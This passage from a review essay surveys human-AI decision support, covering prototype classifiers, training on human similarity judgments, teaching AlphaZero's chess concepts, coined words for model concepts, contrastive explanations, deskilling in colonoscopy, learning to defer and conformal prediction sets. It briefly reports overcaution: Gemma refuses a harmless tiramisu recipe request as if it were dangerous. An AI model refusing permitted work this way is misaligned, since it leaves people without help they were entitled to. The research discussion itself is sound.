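Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the region the model had matched with it. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, which is almost no relationship. For ProtoPNet, there was no statistically significant relationship either. Participants still liked having explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and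 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticize the design of these questions. They argue that fine-grained ratings of a vague quality such as similarity are unreliable, because people disagree about what each point on the scale means. Kim and colleagues also hid the models' similarity scores and marked the matches with rectangles, which often enclose more than the matched region. The objection to rating scales makes the correlations less convincing, but it doesn't apply to the task of picking one of four predictions. Hiding the scores is easier to defend, since participants who saw them could have picked the highest without looking at the birds.

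Davoodi and colleagues replaced the ratings with simple choices and the rectangles with outlines that followed the matched region. They tested six prototype models on birds, cars, and cats and dogs. Participants saw two pairs of images at a time, each showing a prototype and the region a model had matched with it. They marked which pair was conceptually close, or chose "both" or "none". In a separate test, they saw only prototypes and judged whether the outlined part was a relevant and identifying part of the animal or car. The table shows the results for ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and TesNet. TesNet is a later variant of ProtoPNet and did best on both tests.

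| Model | Prototype alone acceptable | Match judged close |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |

People could usually make sense of a TesNet prototype, but in most cases they didn't see why the model had matched it with the new image. The figures for matches may be somewhat low, because a participant who chose one pair may have found the other acceptable but less close. Even so, two experiments with different questions and displays found the same gap between what the models treated as similar and what people saw as similar.

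In a third test, participants saw a model's ten best-matching prototypes, each with a relative score and a class number, and guessed which class the model had chosen. With ProtoPNet they were right 96% of the time. However, Davoodi and colleagues used only cases in which those ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's answer, and participants could succeed by comparing scores and counting class numbers. People can therefore predict ProtoPNet's answer and still be unable to judge whether its comparisons are sound.

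That limits how much the examples can help with a decision. All but one of the models in these tests were right at least 70% of the time, yet people judged fewer than half of their matches to be close. A volunteer who rejected every answer whose match looked wrong would reject many right answers, which is underreliance. If she learned to ignore odd matches, she could no longer use them to catch the model's mistakes.

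Sinhamahapatra and colleagues give examples of these mismatches. ProtoPNet matched a prototype of a rusty blackbird's neck with regions ranging from the eyes to the beak in other photographs. When they cropped a photograph of a western grebe to its head, two of the three closest prototypes came from other species. Everyday objects were easier. In a study with ten classes such as snowmobiles, 15 users correctly guessed the class from ProtoPNet's prototypes 98% of the time and from ProtoTree's 55% of the time. But the users found only 27% of ProtoPNet's individual prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's fully useful for recognizing the class.

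### Training on people's judgments of similarity

If models miss human similarity because training never measures it, developers can add it to the training. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, showed people a reference image and two candidates, and asked which candidate looked more like the reference. They collected 4,000 such judgments about butterflies and moths and 2,000 about chest X-rays. Their model compares whole images instead of parts, and it learns from these judgments and the correct labels together:

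total loss = λ × classification loss + (1 − λ) × triplet loss.

For each judgment, the triplet loss is

max(d(reference, chosen) − d(reference, rejected) + 1, 0),

where d is the distance between two images in the model. If the chosen candidate is at distance 1.0 and the rejected one at 1.4, the loss is 0.6. It reaches zero once the chosen candidate is closer by at least 1. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which gives the two losses equal weight. They use one set of distances for both purposes because an example chosen by a separate similarity model might look convincing but have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answer. They call that persuasion, as opposed to justification.

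Liu and colleagues then distinguish three ways of choosing examples. For justification, the system shows its predicted label with the most similar stored example that has the same label. For neutral support, it shows the most similar example from each class, such as one butterfly and one moth, and leaves out its prediction. For persuasive support, it shows the most similar example from the predicted class and the least similar example from the other class. This makes the prediction look right even when it is wrong, which encourages overreliance. They don't recommend persuasive support for practical use and included it only to test how well the model had captured human judgments of similarity.

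In the main experiments, people without special training classified images with the help of two examples, one from each class. The table shows the percentage they got right for each way the system chose the examples.

| Task | Type of support | Model trained on labels and human judgments | Model trained on labels only | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly or moth | Neutral | 95.3% | 60.5% | 77.5% |
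| Butterfly or moth | Persuasive | 97.8% | 79.5% | not tested |
| Pneumonia or healthy | Neutral | 79.1% | 63.8% | 65.9% |
| Pneumonia or healthy | Persuasive | 90.0% | 77.0% | not tested |

With neutral support, the human judgments raised people's accuracy by 34.8 percentage points for butterflies and moths and by 15.3 for X-rays, compared with examples chosen by a model trained on labels only. Compared with random examples, the gains were 17.8 and 13.2 points. For butterflies and moths, random examples are the more demanding comparison, because people did worse with the labels-only model's examples than with random ones. The labels-only models were right more than 97% of the time on both tasks, so an accurate classifier can still be a bad source of examples.

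It is less clear that people did better because the examples looked more similar to them. Liu and colleagues also showed people an image with each model's chosen example from the same class, and asked which example looked closer to the image. People preferred the choice of the model trained on human judgments only 53.2% of the time for butterflies and moths, and 51.6% for X-rays, which was within chance. Such small preferences can hardly explain a gain of 35 points. The example from the wrong class may matter more. A model trained only to separate butterflies from moths may pick an unusual moth that looks like a butterfly as its nearest moth, which would mislead people. The experiments with people didn't test this directly.

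Simulations by Liu and colleagues also suggest that human judgments of similarity help to the extent that people notice the features that determine the answer. They generated pictures of two fictional insects that differ in head and body size, while the tail and texture carry no information. They then simulated people who judge similarity in different ways. When the simulated person gave equal weight to all four features, training on that person's judgments raised accuracy with neutral support from 92.9% to 100%. When the person looked only at the tail and texture, it rose only from 75.3% to 75.9%. Radiologists probably notice more of the relevant features on X-rays than the untrained volunteers did, but Liu and colleagues didn't test radiologists.

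The experiments also had no group that worked without examples, so the results don't show that people decide better with examples than on their own. Nor do the experiments compare people's decisions with the model's. The 79.1% accuracy on X-rays is far below the model's own, so people would have made more correct decisions by adopting its answer, which neutral support doesn't show them. Liu and colleagues value neutral support because it lets people make up their own minds.

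### Similarity between objects of every kind

Collecting new judgments for each task is expensive. Another line of research tries to bring similarity in general-purpose vision models closer to human judgments, so that developers could use the models for many tasks. Its main source of data is the odd-one-out task, in which people see three images and pick the one that fits least. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) draws on 4.7 million such choices about images of 1,854 objects. To test a network on the same task, researchers find the two images with the closest representations, count the third as the network's choice, and check how often it matches the human choice.

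Better classifiers don't reliably do better on this test. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that larger models trained on ImageNet classified images more accurately, but their similarity judgments didn't consistently match people's more closely. A linear transformation, which only reweights and mixes the numbers a network already produces, substantially improved the match, including on images that weren't used to train the transformation. Much of the information people use to judge similarity is therefore already in the network but has the wrong weight. The match was good for concepts related to food and animals and weak for others, such as sports equipment.

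Pushing a model toward human judgments can also make it less useful for other tasks. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) found this trade-off with the simplest transformation, which discards distinctions that the odd-one-out task doesn't need. The paper explains that the three images are usually of unrelated objects, so people choose by broad category and have little reason to look at fine details. Millions of such choices can teach a model that a sparrow is more like a penguin than a truck, but not which of two streaked chests is more like a Savannah sparrow's.

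People organize concepts in levels, from fine distinctions to coarse ones, and vision models capture these levels poorly. To address this, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, trained one model to imitate human judgments and used it to reshape the representations of other models, a method they call AligNet. The reshaped models matched human choices and human uncertainty more closely on a range of similarity tasks, including a new set of judgments at several levels of detail. They also performed better on other machine-learning tasks and on unfamiliar kinds of images, so bringing a model closer to human judgments need not make it less useful.

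In a test similar to the experiments with prototypes, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared an AligNet model with a model built from the same base without the human alignment. They selected the 200 pairs of images on which the two models disagreed most about similarity and asked people to rate how similar the images in each pair were. People consistently gave higher ratings to the pairs that AligNet treated as similar. Choosing the largest disagreements makes the difference easy to see, so the result is weak evidence of how often the two models would differ on ordinary images.

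People's judgments of similarity also change with context. Given a sparrow, a penguin and a truck, people pair the two birds, but if a robin replaces the truck, they pair the sparrow with the robin. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) reports that models agree better with people when they account for context. Context matters in choosing examples because a birdwatcher deciding between two sparrows needs a comparison that shows how those species differ. AligNet's advantage in the 200 pairs is in judging similarity, and it is not yet known whether examples chosen by such a model help people decide.

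### Letting users split a mixed prototype

Part of the mismatch comes from prototypes that stand for several things at once. For bird models, researchers measure this with purity, the share of a prototype's best-matching patches that show the same body part. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) lists average purities of 0.44 for ProtoPNet and 0.13 for ProtoTree. ProtoTree's low purity helps explain why people in the experiment by Davoodi and colleagues accepted about 90% of its prototypes when shown alone but only 35% of its matches. A picture of a wing looks clear, but the model may also match it with heads and tails.

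YoursProtoP, a method by Michalski and colleagues, lets users correct such prototypes. It builds on PIP-Net, a later prototype model that shows each prototype as the ten patches that match it best. If those patches include both heads and wings, the user labels each one as concept A, concept B or something else. The system then copies the prototype and its weights, and trains one copy on the heads and the other on the wings while most of the network stays fixed. The user never has to name either concept. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models* instead ties named concepts to image parts.

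In the user study, 54 people worked on birds, cars or pets, with 18 in each group. A program had picked the ten prototypes that looked most mixed in each dataset. Participants agreed that 91.7% of the bird prototypes, 86.1% of the car prototypes and 70.6% of the pet prototypes were inconsistent. After splitting them, they rated 88.3%, 84.2% and 80.4% of the split prototypes, respectively, as more consistent. The work took six to ten minutes on average. When Michalski and colleagues ran the splits automatically on the bird model, the average purity of the ten prototypes rose from 0.84 to 0.90, and the model's accuracy stayed at 84.3%.

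These ratings are encouraging but easy to overestimate. The program chose the worst prototypes, which leave the most room for improvement. People rated the results of their own work, without a comparison group, and didn't use the new prototypes to classify anything. For pets, users agreed on only 50% of the labels, possibly because some prototypes mixed more than two concepts. A split that suits one user may not suit another, and a hospital where several doctors share a model would have to decide whose version to use.

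Splitting more prototypes can also lower accuracy, as Michalski and colleagues found on a dataset of artificial birds. Elhadri and colleagues similarly report that human feedback in general can make a model less accurate when the model relies on features that don't match people's intuitions. In their survey, they list the gap between human and computed similarity as an unsolved problem, and note that researchers rarely test these models with domain experts on real tasks.

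## The case for teaching people the model's concepts

Named concepts and training on human similarity judgments both fit the model to the way people already think. If the model has learned something people have missed, a bottleneck of named concepts leaves it out, and human feedback can train it away. Advocates of the opposite approach would keep what the model has learned and teach it to people. Someone who has learned a model's concept can use it when no AI is available and can more easily notice when the AI applies it badly.

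Their standard example comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo won that game. A program limited to concepts Go players had names for might not have chosen that move.

"Concept" has a looser meaning in this work than in a concept bottleneck model. A concept is still something the model detects and uses, but nobody has named it yet.

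### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach such concepts to four of the world's best chess players. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and plays better than any person. Much of what it learned is familiar to people. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between its internal values and human chess concepts. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts AlphaZero had learned that people didn't already know.

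They represent a concept as a vector v that picks out a pattern in AlphaZero's internal values. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, so for any position the search yields a preferred line of play and several weaker ones. Call the network's internal values after move t of the preferred line z⁺(t), and those for a weaker line z⁻(t). Schut and colleagues look for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies

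v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every move t.

The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present, so the concept has to be at least as strong at every step of the chosen plan as in the plans AlphaZero rejected. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Keeping the sum small sets most entries of v to zero, which removes irrelevant information. The positions came from games in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. Choosing positions this way favored ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training.

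Most of the resulting vectors were useless or familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, and it improved faster than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

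To test for novelty, the researchers tried to reconstruct each vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from the same number of patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error at every number of patterns tested. That removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. Because the test only compares games, it may count an idea as new when grandmasters understand it but rarely have occasion to use it.

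All four players in the study were current or former world champions. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
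|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **All** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, showed no change on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which is too small to fit their own counts and makes the result look more certain than it is. With eight gains, two losses and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least about 0.3. A simple test that counts only whether players improved or got worse on each concept gives p = 0.11. The figures are encouraging, but four players and about 50 puzzles per phase are too few to establish much, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

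It is also unclear what the players learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice its queen later and still come out ahead. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept behind this one before the training and two of four afterwards. Yet Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be obvious what this puzzle has in common with another for the same concept.

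The player may have learned the concept, or only that AlphaZero's best move often looks wrong. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility, though they think it less likely with players who routinely look for unusual ideas. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions could have distinguished between the two explanations. They made that comparison when they trained the weaker version of AlphaZero, but not with the grandmasters.

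### New words for a model's concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples because nobody could put the concepts into words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining words for such concepts. It argues that a useful word is general enough to apply in many situations and specific enough to inform the listener. Unlike a paragraph of description, a word can also be combined with other words, as "house" is in "houseboat".

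A new word may also prevent a misunderstanding. OpenAI researchers found a single value inside a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues object that the familiar name encourages people to assume the network's category matches their own. An unfamiliar word would remind people that they still have to find out what it means.

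Hewitt and colleagues concede that people may be able to describe any new idea by combining existing words, but argue that such a description would be too long to use in conversation. That is a good reason to coin words, though it doesn't establish their title's claim that people can't understand AI without them. They also answer the objection that models will come to share people's concepts as they improve. They expect the reverse once models surpass people, because such models will be able to do things that nobody yet knows how to do.

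Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it. The training data are prompts containing the word, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Nothing else in the model changes, so the model behaves exactly as before on text without the word.

All three demonstrations used Google's Gemma model, and two of them put a human concept into it. In one, Gemma never met the length requirements in the test prompts when asked in ordinary English, but did so much more often when a trained word replaced "ensure". In the other, the trained word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so its chance of hitting a randomly chosen target was only about 20% even after 100 guesses. Random guessing would have a 69% chance after ten guesses. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses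 varied much more and hit the target far sooner.

Only the third demonstration tried to convey a concept from the model to people. Gemma scored its own responses, and Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to stand for the ones it scored highly. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. Asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused, as if the recipe might be dangerous. On average, it scored the first kind of response 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2. This shows that Gemma gives refusals low marks, but not that the new word conveys more than plain "good" would. Hewitt and colleagues also didn't test whether people could learn to use any of the words.

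A new word is of little use to people until they know what it means. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) asks the model what its new words mean, with questions such as what responses of this kind are like. For a word trained to produce incorrect answers, the model described incorrect answers, although not every question drew a useful reply for every word. These definitions use existing vocabulary, which is some evidence that old words can explain the new ones.

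### Explanations that improve unaided decisions

People can also learn while using an AI's advice if the explanations address what they don't know. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that most explanations don't. An ordinary explanation lists every reason for the AI's choice, while a contrastive one gives only the reasons for preferring that choice to the answer the person probably had in mind.

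Their task was to pick the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62, does little exercise, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system uses two sets of weights for features such as intensity and flexibility, one learned from an expert's choices and the other from laypeople's. The expert weights select pilates, while the lay weights predict that many people would choose resistance training. For each feature, the system then computes

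expert weight × (fit of pilates − fit of resistance training).

The explanation omits features with a result of zero. Here, flexibility has a positive result and muscle building a negative one. A language model turns these results into a short text: resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

Buçinca and colleagues analyzed data from 628 people. Each person did five tasks alone, then 14 with whatever support their group received, then five more alone. The AI was right on about 71% of the tasks. The table shows average scores on the last five tasks, adjusted for scores on the first five. It also shows how often people followed the AI when it was wrong.

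| Support | Right afterwards, working alone | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted human answer | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random answer | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% | 59% |

People who had seen contrasts with the predicted answer did significantly better on their own than those who had seen ordinary explanations. The difference was eight percentage points, or less than half a question on a five-question test. Ordinary explanations brought no significant improvement over having no AI. While the AI was still helping, accuracy was similar with both kinds of explanation (56% with the predicted contrast and 58% with ordinary explanations), so the contrasts improved learning without measurably reducing accuracy.

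The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable because Buçinca and colleagues excluded people in the AI groups who scored below 20% but, by their description, didn't apply this rule to the group without AI. This may have made the AI groups look better, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of explanation.

Learning more didn't make people better at rejecting wrong advice. The study's design may partly explain this, because whenever the AI was wrong, the predicted human answer shown beside it was wrong too. How competent people felt didn't correlate with how much they had learned. People who scored high on a questionnaire about willingness to consider opposing views benefited more, getting 52% right after the predicted contrasts, compared with 42% for those who scored low.

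The experiment tested people minutes after the training, so it can't show whether they would remember any of it a month later. It also taught them an expert's reasoning in terms they already understood, such as flexibility. The chess study is still the more direct evidence that people can learn a concept nobody had before.

In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) also measured people's unaided play before and after support, and reported that concept-based explanations helped. With only 15 participants per condition, the study could reliably detect only very large effects, roughly three times the difference that Buçinca and colleagues found between contrastive and ordinary explanations.

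### Evidence that people lose skills

Using AI can also make people worse at working alone. Buçinca and colleagues cite accountants whose loss of skill became apparent only after a system they had used for years was discontinued. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for polyps (growths in the bowel, some of which can become cancerous). Detection software draws a box around each suspected polyp on the screen, which shows doctors where to look but doesn't teach them how to recognize a polyp.

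*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that first raised the concern. They used records from four Polish centers to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for other factors.

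Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the study can't show that AI caused the drop. It didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, and it had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. Detection rates may have been falling anyway, or may vary with the season. The mix of patients examined without AI may also have changed once the software was available for others, and statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences.

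A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
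|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, but after adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' final rate was about the same as their first (odds ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.34). The experienced doctors showed no significant change. Of the 13 doctors, six ended with a lower rate than they started with, five with a higher rate, and two with the same rate.

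These results are compatible with the Polish ones, because Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work in months when the doctors were using AI on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. They point to an earlier finding that doctors move their eyes less across the screen when the software is on, a habit that could carry over to unaided examinations and fade once doctors stop using the software.

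The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a real loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the lower end of the confidence interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Inexperienced doctors also tend to improve with practice, and their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss.

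Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a 2026 study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection rates held steady for three years after the software was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving, while the weaker ones showed no significant change. As in the Norwegian trial, ordinary practice during that time could account for some of the improvement or mask a loss.

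## The case for dividing decisions between person and model

Named concepts, prototypes and contrastive explanations all leave a person to judge the AI's answer in every case. Advocates of deferral think that this is the weak step and that better explanations won't fix it. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Who Should Predict?* that people tend to follow an AI's second opinion even when it is wrong, and that such teams rarely do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. They would have either the model or the person answer each case alone, so that a person deciding a case never sees a model's answer to over-rely on.

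Some companies already divide work this way. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the example of Facebook, where software filtered out posts that were easy to recognize as inappropriate and human moderators screened the rest. Such a system needs a rule for deciding which cases the software handles and which go to people.

### When to hand a case over

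Traditionally, a model declines any case on which its confidence falls below a threshold. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected in *Predict Responsibly* that this rule ignores who gets the case next. If a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor who would take over is even worse at it, the model should answer despite its low confidence. Madras and colleagues called their alternative "learning to defer".

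The best rule is the one behind the deferring CBM, without its fixed penalty for asking a person. In each case x, the model would give the answer y that is most likely to be right. The choice made in one case doesn't affect the others, so the team makes the fewest errors if whoever is more likely to be right answers every time. The model should therefore hand the case over when

P(person is right | x) > max P(y is right | x).

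The table applies this to three invented sparrow photographs.

| Photograph | Model's chance for its best answer | Person's chance | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear side view | 95% | 80% | Model |
| Grass in front of the chest | 60% | 75% | Person |
| Blurred bird in flight | 65% | 50% | Model |

The team can expect to get 78% of such photographs right, compared with 73% for the model alone and 68% for the person alone. With a confidence threshold of 70%, the model would also hand over the blurred bird to the person, who can only guess, and the team would do no better than the model alone.

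If both sets of chances are accurate, this rule can't do worse on average than the better of the person and the model, because it picks whichever is more likely to be right in each case. But Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, cite a proof that fixed rules based only on overall accuracy generally can't achieve complementarity.

People may not have time for every case the rule would give them, so Mozannar and colleagues allow a cap on the share of cases handed over. With a cap, it is best to hand over the cases where the person's advantage is largest. People may also have information the model lacks, such as what the bird's song sounded like. The rule can account for this only on average, because the choice to hand over a case is made before the person has looked at it.

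### Learning the rule from records

As with the deferring CBM, developers have to estimate these chances from records of past cases. One method is to train a classifier, train a second model to predict when the person will be right, and compare the two chances of being right. Mozannar and Sontag argue that this wastes the classifier's capacity on cases the person would handle anyway. A classifier too simple to fit every case should be trained mainly for those where the person is weak. In their simulations of this situation, learning the classifier and the deferral rule together raised the team's accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

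Their method adds "hand over" to the list of possible answers. A model for two species then has three outputs, which are probabilities that add up to 1. For each past case, training minimizes

−log(output for the right species) − c × log(output for "hand over"),

where c is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. Cases the person got right therefore raise the output for "hand over", while cases the person got wrong train only the species outputs.

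With enough data and a flexible enough model, each output approaches the corresponding chance of being right divided by 1 plus the person's chance of being right. For the bird behind grass, the outputs would be 0.60/1.75 = 34% for the likelier species, 0.40/1.75 = 23% for the other and 0.75/1.75 = 43% for "hand over", so the person gets the case. For the blurred bird, they would be 43%, 23% and 33%, so the model answers. Dividing every chance by the same number doesn't change which is highest, so the method reproduces the best rule.

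Madras and colleagues had used a different loss, which adds up the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the cases it passes on. In their simulations, it made teams more accurate or fairer even when the decision-maker was biased or inconsistent. But when Mozannar and Sontag tried a version of it on photographs, the model learned never to pass a case on. Its loss on the training images fell toward zero while the person's stayed the same, so passing cases on did not reduce the total loss.

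Mozannar and Sontag also tested deferral on small photographs in ten classes. About 50 online workers had labeled each photograph, and the test simulated an average worker by drawing from those labels. This simulated worker was right 95.2% of the time. The model answered 52% of the photographs itself, got 99.2% of those right, and deferred the rest to the worker. Together they were right 96.3% of the time, a small gain over the worker alone, but the worker had only about half as many photographs to label. Training the two models separately gave 95.1%, no better than the worker alone.

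Dividing decisions can also make a team less fair than either the person or the model alone. In a test on hate speech, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier and 3 for a simulated person, but 45 for the team that used separately trained models. Training the models together did not significantly reduce the team's gap.

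### Why the rule is hard to learn

The records are expensive to collect. For chest X-rays, each one might require three radiologists to agree on the right answer and a fourth to give a separate reading. In the test with online workers, Mozannar and Sontag used workers' answers for only 5,000 of the 55,000 training photographs. They trained a model to predict where the worker would err and used its predictions for the rest. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) proposes choosing which cases a person labels so that a few answers are enough to learn where that person tends to go wrong.

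People also differ, so a rule learned from the pooled records of many decision-makers fits an average person and may not suit the one on duty. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling because people often make similar mistakes. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) treats each person or model as a separate option with its own cost, which requires information about each one.

A person's accuracy can also change, although the basic theory treats it as fixed. Deferral itself could change it. A radiologist who receives only the difficult scans may tire sooner or get out of practice on ordinary ones, and the system would keep using her old accuracy until someone collected new records. Researchers have begun to study deferral under changing conditions, but the experiments described above all used simulated people or fixed records, so they can't show how people respond to getting hard cases all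 the time.

Even with unlimited records, finding a good classifier and deferral rule together can be computationally hard. Mozannar and colleagues proved this for a simple setting with two possible answers, where the classifier and the deferral rule each divide the cases with a straight line (or a flat surface, if there are more than two input values). If one line could classify every case correctly, a computer could find it efficiently. But when some pair of lines would make no errors, no efficient algorithm can be relied on to find a pair with an error rate even slightly below 50%, the rate for coin tosses, unless NP = RP. That would mean fast randomized algorithms exist for a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

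In the proof, the person always answers "no". The team therefore answers "yes" only when the model keeps the case and the classifier answers "yes", so its "yes" region is the overlap of two half-planes. Computer scientists already knew that learning such overlaps is hard, and an efficient way to learn deferral would also solve that problem.

This result covers the worst case, and real data may be easier. Mozannar and colleagues also give a method that finds the best pair of lines exactly for moderately large datasets, and a new loss function for larger ones. Still, when a deferral system performs badly, there may be a good division of cases that its training failed to find.

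### Narrowing the options

A model can also do part of the work on every case by ruling out unlikely answers and leaving the person to choose among the rest. The remaining options are called a prediction set. A technique called conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the right answer with a guaranteed frequency.

Suppose developers want sets that contain the right species at least 80% of the time. They take nine photographs that the model wasn't trained on and note the probability it gave to the right species in each: 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%. They count down this list to position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up if necessary, where n is the number of photographs and α is the allowed error rate. Here that is (9 + 1)(1 − 0.2) = 8, and the eighth value is 30%. The set for any new photograph includes every species the model gives a probability of at least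 30%.

If the model gives 50% to Savannah sparrow, 35% to Le Conte's, 10% to song sparrow and 5% to Nelson's, the person chooses between Savannah and Le Conte's. If it gives 92% to Savannah, that is the only option. The guarantee holds because a new photograph from the same source as the other nine is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of landing in the top eight, in which case the set includes the right species. The guarantee is an average over all photographs, so the sets may miss more often on difficult ones.

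Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether people should be free to choose an answer outside the classifier's prediction set. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted distorted images into 16 categories. People were right 76.0% of the time without help, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. In the strict version, people had to choose from the set, while in the lenient version they could also pick "Other" and name another category. People were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive setting of α.

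This supports the idea that people shouldn't have to judge when to trust the AI, at least for untrained people and everyday images. But under the strict version, someone who would have been right alone is certain to be wrong whenever the set leaves out the right answer. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) show how to keep such cases below a chosen frequency, but find a trade-off with accuracy.

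Varying the size of the set also seems to help. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 450 people to receive no help, the model's top three answers, or conformal sets that contained the right answer about as often as the top three did. Participants could always choose an answer outside the set. Those given conformal sets were significantly more accurate than those given the top three on all three tasks: recognizing objects, judging the emotion in online comments and classifying names in sentences.

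On the comments, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three, but the model alone was right 67.2% of the time. The model alone also did better on the names. People with conformal sets beat both the model and people without help only on the objects, which participants saw for about a fifth of a second. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer. Such a set is the same as label-only advice that appears only when the model is confident, so much of the benefit may have little to do with choosing among alternatives.

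### Splitting a question into parts

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of dividing work between people and a model on harder questions, which covered long documents, factual searches, graduate-level science and the detection of deception. More than 420 people recruited online and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered the questions.

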